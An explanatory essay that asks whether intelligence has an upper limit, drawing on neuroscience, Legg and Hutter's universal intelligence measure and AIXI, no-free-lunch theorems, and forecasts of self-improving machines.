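# Is There a Ceiling on Intelligence? Neural Hierarchy, the Limits of Brains, and Whether Evolution or Machines Can Go Beyond the Human Level

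## The argument and its terms

A ceiling on intelligence is a level of ability that a given kind of thinking system cannot exceed. Intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals or solve problems across a wide range of situations. The system might be a brain, a computer or something not yet built. Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists disagree about whether such a ceiling exists, how far above the human level it lies if it does, and what kind of system could come near it. The human level is a range, from the typical adult to the best expert.

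Much of the modern debate comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, recast Good's reasoning as numbered premises, so that an opponent would have to say which one is false. Another argument reaches a similar conclusion from the structure of the brain: intelligence comes from networks built in levels, nothing in that design indicates an upper limit, and so there is no reason to think that evolution or engineering must stop at the human level. This argument can also be stated as numbered premises, once a few terms from neuroscience are defined.

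### Neurons, brains and artificial networks

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. Each one receives signals from other neurons through short branching fibres. When enough signals arrive close together, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse down a single long fibre called the axon. The axon meets other cells at junctions called synapses, where the pulse usually releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses can grow stronger or weaker, and much of learning consists of these changes. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) puts the human brain at about 100 billion neurons and between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb.

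The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and in humans it handles much of perception, language and planning. Its regions form a hierarchy, in which each level processes the output of the level below. In vision, for example, neurons in the first cortical region respond to edges, neurons further along respond to shapes, and some further still respond to faces.

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function, run on a computer, that is loosely based on this plan. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights (the counterpart of synapse strengths), adds up the results and outputs a number. The units are arranged in layers, and the number of layers is the network's depth. To train the network, engineers feed it examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce its errors. The language models behind today's chatbots are very large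 networks of this kind.

### The five steps

1. Intelligence arises from networks that work in levels.
2. Adding levels or units to such a network adds intelligence, and no top to this process is in view.
3. Evolution produced the human brain by additions of this kind.
4. Nothing marks the present human level as the end of the process.
5. Therefore smarter beings will probably appear, through evolution or through engineering.

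Premise 1, that brains work in levels, is a fairly secure biological claim. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) treats biological neural networks as hierarchical and links this to the resources needed to create connections, maintain them and send signals through them. Brains place their neurons so as to keep long connections few. The pressure to limit wiring pushes evolving networks towards sparse connections and semi-separate modules, and may also push them towards hierarchy. But if levels exist partly because they reduce wiring, their presence in the brain does not yet show that they are what makes it intelligent. Showing that requires looking at how performance changes when a network gains levels.

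Engineers can run that test directly on artificial networks, so they can check the first half of premise 2, that additions help. The second half, "no top in view", is a mathematical claim, and it is easy to misjudge because a quantity can rise at every step and still have a ceiling. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gives the example of a system whose every improvement is half the size of the one before. If it starts at 100 and gains 50, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, it improves forever but never passes 200.

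Growth that will eventually level off can look unlimited at first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), which studies what happens when AI systems help to build better AI systems, uses the standard equation for growth with a ceiling. Ability A grows at the rate kA − kA²/K, where k sets the speed and K is the ceiling. When A is one per cent of K, the subtracted term reduces the growth rate by only one per cent, so the curve is almost indistinguishable from unlimited exponential growth, and an observer at that point would see no sign of a ceiling even if there were one.

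Premise 3, on how the human brain came about, is a claim about biological history. Chalmers uses evolution more modestly. He reasons that since evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. His argument requires evolution to have worked mechanically, but not by stacking levels, and it includes no forecast of what evolution will do next. Chalmers also distinguishes methods of making minds that their users can easily improve, which he calls extendible, from those they can't. Writing software is extendible. Biological reproduction is not obviously so, since parents can't improve the process to have cleverer children, though genetic engineering might change that.

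Whether the human level is an end point (premise 4) depends on the system, so answering it draws on all three fields. It is a question of physics and biology for creatures made of neurons, of engineering for machines, and of mathematics for any possible mind.

The conclusion covers two forecasts, and one could be right while the other is wrong. Smarter beings will evolve only if natural selection favours greater intelligence over many generations. Smarter machines will be built only if people are able and willing to build them, so Chalmers qualifies his own conclusion with "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention. The absence of a known barrier is therefore not enough to establish either forecast.

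### Capability and the efficiency of learning

The argument also depends on the word intelligence, which people use in two senses. It can mean capability, which is how well a system performs across many tasks, or efficiency at acquiring new skills, which is how much a system gains from its existing knowledge and practice. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) similarly divide published definitions of general machine intelligence into those about what a system can do and those about what it can learn to do.

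*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the fullest statement of the efficiency meaning. Chollet's complaint about capability is that, given unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, engineers can bring a system to any level of skill at a chosen task without making it any better at the next one. His example is chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn. We can't infer that ability from a chess program's play, because the intelligence that produced its skill was largely that of its programmers.

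He therefore defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a stated scope of tasks, correcting for what it knew beforehand (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how far the test situations differ from the practised ones. The formal version separates the learner from the "skill program" it produces, which is a routine for a single task. During training, the learner encounters situations from the task, receives feedback, and keeps rewriting the skill program. The finished program is then tested on new situations without the learner. For example, the procedure that trains a game-playing network is a learner, while the trained network that plays one game is only a skill program. If two learners have similar priors and the same amount of practice, the one that produces more skilled programs is more intelligent.

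The case for a ceiling depends on which of the two meanings one uses. Capability has no obvious maximum, although whether it has one in principle depends partly on how one measures it. Efficiency is a ratio of results to inputs, and it is natural to think such a ratio has a best possible value. In 2019 Chollet saw no reason in advance to treat human efficiency as that upper bound, and thought people might build more efficient systems. In a later post, which Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compares raising it to making a ball rounder, which has a limit, rather than a tower taller, which does not. According to Towell, Chollet now places humans close to the bound and thinks people can get most of the advantages of machines, such as speed, memory and perfect recall, from outside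 tools.

Towell's best objection is that those tools don't remove the limits of working memory. A notebook can hold 500 variables, but its owner can still relate only about seven of them at a time, and so can't see a pattern that exists only across all 500. His example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which depend on thousands of interacting parts. The example is weaker than he supposes, because AlphaFold trained on more than a hundred thousand protein structures that biologists had already worked out in the laboratory, so by Chollet's standard much of its skill comes from experience rather than intelligence. But the five-step argument is about capability, and there the objection holds, because a machine that learns no more efficiently than a person could still solve problems that no person can if it had far more experience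 and a far larger working memory.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) calls "human level" a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. People once saw mastery of chess as a peak of intellect, then thought less of it once machines achieved it. Machines also combine abilities far above ours with mistakes that few people would make, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any single scale could rank such a mixture without arbitrary choices. "Smarter" in the argument's conclusion is therefore clearest when it means better at most things. "Superintelligence" means a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual fields.

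In a single field the comparison is easy, and there the human level sometimes turns out to be low. Goldfeder and colleagues ask whether Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is any good at chess. Compared with other people he is superb. Compared with programs that are not particularly hard to write, he is not, and they conclude that humans in general are bad at the game. (Whether the human mind is nonetheless universal, able to learn anything given enough time and memory, is a separate dispute.)

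### Six ceilings

Ord distinguishes several places at which the rise of a self-improving AI could level off.

| Ceiling | What stops the rise | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner must do experiments to gain knowledge, can lose an unbalanced game and may be unable to predict a chaotic system | A perfect chess player with only a king loses to a competent player with a full set of pieces |
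| Intelligence per unit of resource | Even with the best hardware and algorithms, matter and energy run short | A town with one power station can run only so many machines, however good the machines are |
| Type of hardware | The best silicon chip may fall far below what physics allows | No improvement to the vacuum tube would have led to a computer that fits in a pocket |
| Type of algorithm | The best neural network may get less out of its computation than some other method would | A person who searches a telephone book page by page cannot keep up with one who keeps halving the pages that remain |
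| Training data | Records of some skills are thin, above all where people cannot put the skill into words | A system with every cookery book in its training data still lacks the feel of dough that is ready to bake |
| An earlier stall | Weaknesses in the starting system end the climb before any of the limits above | A self-taught tennis player with a faulty grip stops improving long before reaching the limits of the body |

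Ord observes that discussions of runaway AI sometimes tacitly assume that improvement would end only at the limits of intelligence itself, and so describe the resulting system as omniscient or perfectly rational. A system could stop improving well short of those limits and still be far more intelligent than humans. It could also start improving again when somebody changed the hardware or the algorithm. Resources are harder to increase. Our solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow, with resources growing no faster than the volume of the region reached, which increases with the cube of time.

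Foresight Institute's *intelligence and the chinese room* argues that intelligence per unit of computation, at least, must have a maximum. It uses John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following written rules. If there were no limit to the intelligence a program could get from each operation, the right rules would let this man run a mind in real time or faster by shuffling files by hand. That is absurd, so there must be a limit, though the argument doesn't show where it lies.

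Although Ord wrote the list for machines, most of it also applies to brains. Neurons are a type of hardware, 20 watts of power and the size of the skull are limits on resources, and an evolving species can stall early. Chalmers calls this last possibility a local maximum, where more intelligent systems may exist but there is no easy path to them from systems like us. Someone can therefore accept premise 4 for intelligence in general but reject it for primates.

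### Near the limit or far from it

Carlsmith starts from the view that human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit." He points out that the brain is constrained by its number of cells, its energy supply, the speed of its signals, the reliability of its parts, its memory, and the rate at which information gets in and out. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) describes how the last constraint affects people. Brains cannot copy information directly to one another, so people have to share their experience through language and culture, as when a Go player studies the games of earlier generations. Carlsmith thinks it very likely that other possible minds, free of some or all of these constraints, could reason and learn much better than we do. He finds further support in the spread of ability among people and between species, and in the tasks at which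 machines already match or beat us.

A sceptic could reply that these same constraints may be the ceiling for any creature made of neurons. *The Physical Limits to Genius*, in Scientific American, asked whether the brain has approached a hard limit on its ability to process information. Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies neural coding, told the magazine that he had never seen the point discussed, even in science fiction. Carlsmith's case is therefore stronger for machines than for our descendants.

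The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a reason that does apply to biology. In a passage that appears in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, he suggests that humans are probably the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we fill the role because we got there first. On this argument, once a lineage becomes just clever enough to build a civilisation, it does so quickly by evolutionary standards, before selection has had time to go much further. If so, we should expect to be close to the minimum intelligence required. This is a good reason to doubt that evolution had finished increasing our intelligence, but it does not locate the maximum, which could be close to that minimum.

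Walsh, a computer scientist, takes a middle position. Any thinking machine must obey physical limits such as the speed of light, though he grants that an electronic one would probably have much more room within them than a brain. Complex systems may also have limits that emerge from their complexity. He cites Dunbar's number, a cap of somewhere between 100 and 250 on a person's stable relationships, which is based on the relation between brain size and group size in primates. Intelligence may have a similar limit. Walsh sees no reason to suppose that this limit is at or near the human level, or that it is far beyond it. In 2016 he expected machines to overtake people within 30 or 40 years, but he argued against the idea that runaway growth would follow.

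Chalmers sees little initial plausibility in the idea that humans are at the limit of intelligence, and Walsh would agree. They differ over what follows from not knowing where the limit is. Premise 4 stands even if nobody knows, because nothing marks the human level as the limit. But premise 4 would be true whether the limit were slightly above the best human mind or a thousand times higher, and only the higher limit would leave room for superintelligence.

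## Whether intelligence has a maximum in principle

Showing that intelligence has a maximum requires a way to score it. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, turns almost the same definition of intelligence as the one above into a formula that scores any agent, meaning anything that perceives and acts. The score cannot exceed 1, and one ideal agent gets the highest score possible.

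### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In their simplest example, a player guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and a player who guesses right wins the coins as a reward. Nearly any task fits this format, because an environment can give rewards for winning a game, solving a puzzle or finding food.

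An agent's universal intelligence is the reward it can expect, added up over all environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent. The formula treats it purely as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far, so it could be a person, a program or a random number generator.
- μ (mu) is an environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer program can describe, including those that involve chance.
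- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth.
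- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

The weights are a formal version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58, which hardly anyone would guess. An agent that favors simple patterns earns a higher score.

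Breadth also raises the score. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has a very low universal intelligence, because chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue gets little reward in other environments. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward in the past scores higher, since it gets some reward in almost every environment.

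The score has an upper limit because the expected reward in each environment is at most 1 and the weights of all the environments add up to no more than 1. This is partly because Legg and Hutter capped the rewards to keep an infinite sum finite. The coin game has a limit that doesn't depend on the cap. With two fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best strategy is to guess one head every time and be right half the time. If the coins are biased, a clever player will notice after some rounds and change the guess, but there is still a best guess that more intelligence can't improve on.

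### The best possible agent

The agent with the highest score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. At every turn, AIXI considers all the computable environments it might be in and weights each one by its simplicity and by how well it accounts for what has happened so far. It then works through every future that could follow from each available action and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. AIXI has the maximum score almost by definition, because the score is the expected reward over all the weighted environments, which is exactly what AIXI maximises.

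AIXI has the highest score, but an agent built for a particular environment can beat it there, because AIXI must first find out which environment it is in. An intelligent agent can also be unlucky. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn, handing over the note whenever the answer is yes. After a dozen rounds any sensible player says yes every time, but the man plans to shoot whoever says yes in round 13. A less intelligent player who has not spotted the pattern may say no and live. In this theory, intelligence means making the best choice given what one knows, even though that choice sometimes ends badly.

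No one can build AIXI, because it depends on a quantity that is impossible to compute. This quantity, K, is the length of the shortest program that describes an environment. Finding it would mean trying shorter programs to see whether any of them also works, and some of those would run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). Even if K were known, the search through all possible futures would be far too large to carry out.

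Some uncomputable quantities can still be approached by a program that keeps revising its answer and eventually gets close, although nobody can tell when it has done so. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *On the Computability of AIXI* that exact AIXI cannot be approached even in this way. One reason is that two actions may have exactly equal value, and establishing that they do is harder than choosing between them. A program can approach a version of AIXI that accepts any action whose value is within a small margin of the best and defines future reward slightly differently. They also note that over a fixed number of turns the best policy is a finite list of responses, which a computer could store. Agents very close to the maximum therefore exist in the mathematical sense, but no general procedure can produce the lists.

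### Ceilings in games and in the world

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, used games to examine what a maximum score means for Good's idea of machines that design ever better machines. Suppose the world consisted only of tic-tac-toe. Many strategies never lose, children can learn one, and no being could play better. Intelligence in that world has a ceiling that people have already reached, and faster machines would play the same moves sooner.

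Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every line of play to the end of the game and work backwards, but there are too many lines for this to be feasible. Hutter thought that the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player, and that one could easily design a game that all the matter within our reach could not play perfectly. Such games have a ceiling that players can approach but not reach. He sees universal intelligence the same way, with AIXI as the ceiling that real agents can only approach.

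Progress toward a maximum could look like a slowing climb or an explosion, depending on the scale used to measure it. If a chess program's skill is I on a scale where perfect play is 1, Hutter's alternative scale replaces I with 1/(1 − I). The programs keep the same order, but one at 0.9 scores 10, one at 0.99 scores 100, and the score goes to infinity as I approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since a program at 0.999 seems only slightly better than one at 0.998, and a perfect program seems a thousand times better than one at 0.001, not infinitely better. But he adds that among agents close to the top, a tiny advantage could still decide who survives or holds power, as split seconds decide races.

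Ord finds the same ambiguity in measures that engineers already use. Chess players' Elo ratings come from a model in which each player has a strength, and the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their strengths. Elo is a logarithm of strength, and on the usual scale each doubling of strength adds about 120 points. It is therefore correct to describe a program that gains 120 points every year as improving linearly in rating or exponentially in strength.

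If strength grows without limit, so does the rating, because the rating is a logarithm of strength. In Ord's other example, one measure has a limit and the other does not. A system that gets 99 per cent of its tasks right fails on average once in 100 tasks, and one that gets 99.9 per cent right fails once in 1,000. As accuracy approaches 100 per cent, the average time between failures goes to infinity. This is exactly Hutter's 1/(1 − I), and here the infinite value describes a machine that makes no mistakes at one kind of task. Whether a graph shoots upwards or flattens is therefore not evidence of whether ability has a ceiling. Tic-tac-toe has a ceiling on any scale, because there is a way of playing that nothing can beat.

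Hutter also asked where people stand between zero and the maximum. Nobody has measured this. *Universal Intelligence* leaves open whether humans score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for processing signals from human sense organs. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition unsuited to testing real agents directly. Hutter wondered whether people are already nearly optimal at achieving their goals, because behaviour once dismissed as irrational often turns out to be sensible when the person's real goal is known. "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either", he wrote. If it were true, advanced machines would differ from us mainly in speed and available information, and people could follow what the machines did by recording it and replaying it slowly.

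He is doubtful because dogs are more intelligent than worms and people more intelligent than dogs, and he knows of no good argument that the series ends with us. This is only an extrapolation. Games give firmer evidence, though not about intelligence in general. Chess programs play better than Carlsen, so people are well short of the ceiling in chess.

### Whose maximum?

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the formula has a weakness, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in or, in their terms, on the "reference machine" that runs it. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the whole game takes one short word and so carries a large weight. Translating between languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the translating program. But each added bit halves the weight, so a 100-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about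 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can largely determine an agent's intelligence score. For any computable policy, such as repeating one action forever, they constructed a reference machine that gives great weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but withholds all reward forever once it departs from it. An AIXI that uses this machine will follow the policy unless it already expects very little future reward. Its score, measured with a more ordinary reference machine, can then be close to the minimum. Conversely, any computable policy scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter concluded that this kind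 of intelligence score is "entirely subjective". AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only if it and the measure use the same reference machine, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had already noted.

These machines are contrived, and one could insist on a simple one instead, but nobody has found an agreed way of choosing the simplest. Every reference machine gives a scale with a maximum, but which agent reaches it depends on the machine.

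The choice of reference machine matters more for action than for prediction. AIXI can falsely believe that an action will be punished, never try it, and so keep the belief indefinitely. A predictor sees the right answer after every guess, and changing its reference machine adds only a fixed number of extra errors. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) reduces the dependence further by giving Solomonoff induction, the prediction method inside AIXI, access to everything its user already knows, including any other computer language. The paper proves that, apart from a fixed constant, another predictor can do better only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data. Since no program can create such information, this is a fairly solid ceiling on learning from data, though reaching it also requires unlimited computing.

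Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, draws a more radical lesson from the problem of the reference machine. He thinks it is a mistake to rate software by itself, because what it does depends on the hardware that runs it. He starts instead with a physical system that can register only certain distinctions in the world, which he calls its vocabulary. A policy is a rule that narrows down the system's possible outputs. He argues that the "weakest" rule that fits the examples seen so far, meaning the one that rules out the least, is the most likely to hold in new cases. Somebody who has eaten three red apples safely could conclude that apples are safe or that red apples picked on a Monday are safe, and the first rule covers more cases. Bennett's maximum of intelligence is the weakest correct rule in the vocabulary that allows the weakest correct rules.

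No physical system can reach the maximum, because real vocabularies are finite and very large ones make tasks intractable. Bennett infers that general AI will be "safer, but more limited, than theorised". This inference goes further than the proof supports, because the proof treats all tasks as equally likely, which is a strong assumption about the world, and does not establish how far the maximum lies above human intelligence.

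### Limits that bind every reasoner

Some limits on intelligence hold under any formula for it. The clearest is randomness, as in the coin game. Bennett remarks that intelligence is no advantage to someone trying to find meaning in random noise.

Chaotic systems follow fixed rules but magnify small errors until prediction fails. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day and makes the forecast useless after ten days, when it has grown about a thousandfold. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only ten days, and so would each further thousandfold improvement. A forecast for day 100 would need measurements about 10²⁷ times better than the original ones. Even a perfect theory of the atmosphere wouldn't remove this limit, because it comes from errors in the measurements. Chaos restricts action less than forecasting, though. A person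 balancing a broom on one palm can't foresee where it will be in a minute but can keep it upright with small corrections.

A problem is intractable if its answer takes too long to find. A plan with 30 yes-or-no choices has about a billion versions, and one with 40 has about a trillion. If the only method is to check every version, a computer a thousand times faster can handle just ten more choices. Planning can be this hard. When an agent sees only part of its situation, even deciding whether some plan would beat a given target belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method. Intelligence still helps, because a good planner finds a satisfactory plan without checking every possible plan, but it can't guarantee that the plan is the best one.

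No method can solve certain other problems in full generality, however long it runs. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) lists only two things that no machine could do, however intelligent it was. It could not break the laws of physics or compute a function that Turing's idealised computer cannot. He is wary of longer lists because experts once declared that no machine would ever invent logical proofs or beat a top professional at Go. He connects the two items through the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that Turing's computer can compute any function that a physical process can. Physicists have good evidence for the thesis but no proof. If it holds, better machines can make some calculations faster but can't solve the halting problem in general, though they can still determine whether a great many particular programs halt.

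The same kind of reasoning rules out a perfect predictor. For any program that forecasts the next digit in a series of 0s and 1s, a second program can run the first and always output the digit it rated less likely. The first program is then wrong at every step, while a simple program that reverses its forecasts is always right. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that every computable predictor can be defeated this way.

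Finally, some facts come only from experiments. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody can discover how a cell ages just by thinking about the existing literature, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living cells also take months or years because cells grow at their own pace. Kelly overstates the need for new experiments, since a better reasoner could learn more from existing results and choose more informative experiments. Ebtekar and colleagues distinguish more carefully between what can be found by computation and what requires observation. They suggest that, with infinite computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the network design behind today's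 language models, but he could not have deduced what astronomers have observed with modern telescopes.

### Is there one scale?

Kelly also thinks the question of a maximum wrongly treats intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, that can be turned up from mouse to genius and beyond. He sees it as many separate abilities. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Engineers always face trade-offs, so he expects no mind to excel at everything. He thinks each ability has a limit, as physical quantities do. He asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" and wants to know what evidence there is that humans are not.

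Kelly's doubts about a single ranking have mathematical support. Leike and Hutter proved that across all computable environments no agent dominates another, meaning that none does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. For any way of behaving, however foolish, some computable environment rewards exactly that. So people do not dominate worms either. If "smarter" required superiority in every conceivable environment, nothing would be smarter than anything else. Kelly's own remark that squirrels exceed us at remembering acorns depends on comparing minds one task at a time. The proof does not rule out a looser sense of "smarter", better at most things, and superintelligence requires only that.

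His question about the maximum also has a partial answer. Each ability may well have a limit, but machines have surpassed people in arithmetic, memory and chess, so the human level is not the limit for those abilities. The question remains open for abilities in which no machine has overtaken people.

### No free lunch

In a 2017 essay on his site The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that superintelligence is impossible. He starts from a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. As *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) summarises it, no method of searching for the best solution is better than any other on average across all possible problems. In 1996, Wolpert had proved a similar result for learning from examples.

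Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the reason with a small example. An unknown rule assigns to each number from 0 to 18 a number from the same range. Someone observes that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, and has to say where 0 goes. Most people would guess 0. But 19¹⁶ rules, about 288 quintillion, fit the three observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers. If every rule is equally likely, any guess, including 0, has a 1 in 19 chance of being right. Experience with earlier puzzles doesn't help, because all possible sequences of puzzles are equally likely too.

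That result depends on weighting all the rules equally. Writing down one of these rules as a bare list takes about 81 bits, and almost all of them have no pattern that would allow a much shorter description. A uniform average is therefore almost entirely over patternless worlds, where nothing can be learned and intelligence is useless. Our world does have patterns. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) makes this argument for science, where the regularity of natural law gives problems a structure that some strategies exploit better than others. Evolution is further evidence that the rules are not equally likely. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures that each embody one rule and die when it gives a wrong answer. If the original population is a uniform sample of all rules, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Real populations do adapt, because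 their starting mixture was never uniform. Simple chemical mechanisms compute simple functions, and those turned out to be useful.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) correctly argues a narrower point, that no ability to learn is general in an absolute sense. Doing well on some tasks always means doing badly on others, so any claim of generality assumes a particular range of tasks. This is why the universal intelligence score needs its weights. But people, lizards and machines all live in the same world, so one can still compare how well they do at the tasks that come up in it.

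Hoel accepts that the theorem ignores how likely each world is. He relies instead on a looser "No Free Lunch principle", that a gain in one ability always brings a loss in another. His analogy is a superorganism that would survive heat better than deep-vent bacteria, multiply faster than any microbe and hunt better than a pack of orcas, which can be defined but never made. He also cites work in which simple game-playing programs each did well at some computer games and badly at others. In a later note to the essay, he concedes that single systems now do well at many tasks. He expects AI of roughly human generality in his lifetime but still rules out superintelligence.

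The analogy is too demanding, because the superorganism has to beat every specialist in its own habitat, while a superintelligence has to beat only people. With equal resources, a program devoted entirely to Go may well beat one that must also write stories, but the more general program could still be better than any human at both. Resources needn't be equal, either. One reader of Hoel's essay replied that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems despite the theorem, and that software can rearrange itself for each task in a way that a body cannot. The same reader accepted that there may be a boundary at which every gain requires a loss elsewhere, but thought that humans could be a long way from it. Speed also has an absolute limit, the speed of light, but people have built machines that go far faster than they can run.

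## Whether adding levels to a neural network adds intelligence without limit

A network could stop improving long before it reached the limits that apply to every reasoner, even if those limits lie far above the human level. The five-step argument assumes otherwise. Its second premise is that adding levels or units to a network adds intelligence, with no upper limit in sight. But neuroscientists, engineers and psychologists mean different things by "level", and evidence that levels help in one sense may not apply to the others.

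### Regions, layers and orders of task

In neuroscience, a level usually means a region of the cortex. The cortex has six layers of cells (unrelated to the layers of an artificial network), and anatomists rank regions by the layers in which the connections between them start and end. Signals going up the hierarchy leave layer 3 of one region and enter layer 4 of the next. Signals going down start in layer 6 and end mainly in layer 1. In the classical account, the brain recognises whole objects only after signals have gone up several levels.

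Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025) argue in *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* that the cortex is not a strict hierarchy. The first and second visual regions both receive input from the eye. The main regions for sight, hearing and touch connect directly to one another in both directions, and none ranks above the others. Hawkins and colleagues call this arrangement a heterarchy because some connections run from level to level, but regions at different levels also work in parallel.

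In an artificial network, a level is a layer of units, and engineers choose the number of layers. In the simplest networks, the layers form a strict sequence without loops or shortcuts, which makes these networks more hierarchical than the brain.

The psychologist Michael Commons uses levels to describe tasks. In his Model of Hierarchical Complexity, a task belongs to a higher order than others if doing it means organising those others in a way that is not arbitrary. Long multiplication, for example, consists of multiplying and adding single digits, and works only if these steps are arranged correctly. Adding up a column of fifty numbers takes longer but stays at the order of simple addition, because the numbers can be added in any sequence. Commons's *Introduction to the model of hierarchical complexity* (2008) has fifteen orders, covering performances "from those of machines to creative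 geniuses". Learning Discourses' *Model of Hierarchical Complexity*, a summary for educators, has seventeen, starting from zero, so the number depends partly on how one draws up the list.

*Intelligent control with hierarchical stacked neural networks*, a patent based on Commons's model, places a robot that vacuums a house unaided at order 2, crows that make very simple tools at order 5, and chimpanzees, which often make simple tools, at order 7. Humans reached order 10 when they began making special-purpose tools and altering each one to fit its use.

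A system can easily gain levels in one of these senses without gaining them in another. A child who learns long multiplication moves up an order without growing a new region of cortex, and a network a hundred layers deep may only distinguish cats from dogs.

### What Commons and Hawkins expected from more levels

In 2008 Commons proposed that engineers build a separate neural network for each order of task and stack the networks in that sequence. In the patented procedure, designers break a task down into the simpler behaviours it requires and assign each behaviour to a network of the matching order. The hardest behaviour determines how many networks the stack needs, up to fifteen. Information moves up the stack, and the designers reward or correct each network for its own part of the work, whereas some earlier designs gave feedback only at the top. Commons wanted to begin where evolution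 did, with reflexes like those of sea slugs and jellyfish, and to add each network only when the one below was stable.

The stack stops at fifteen networks because his list of orders stops there. But he also predicted robots that build their own successors and "can add layers upon layers of functions", and he expected our species to lose the competition with them. *Hyper Smart Developmentally Based Stacked Neural Networks*, a later version of the proposal by Leite and Commons, promises androids "at least as smart as humans". Neither the list nor the prediction settles whether there is a ceiling. A list of the tasks that people and animals perform can't show what lies beyond them, and defining a harder order of task does not show that any network could learn it.

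Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who founded the handheld-computer company Palm before turning to neuroscience, made a similar forecast based on the anatomy of the cortex. His 2004 book *On Intelligence* describes the cortex as a hierarchical memory that stores patterns and uses them to make predictions. He expected that engineers could copy this design in silicon and extend it. More levels would let the machine recognise higher-order patterns, larger regions would let it remember more detail, and new senses, each with its own hierarchy, would let it build better models of the world.

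Hawkins thought that a very large memory system might become too cluttered to be useful, or might fail as it approached some theoretical limit. He wrote that we are "probably not even close" to that limit, because human brains grew large very recently in evolutionary time. But recent growth is weak evidence that we are far from the limit, since a teenager who has just had a growth spurt may or may not have reached adult height.

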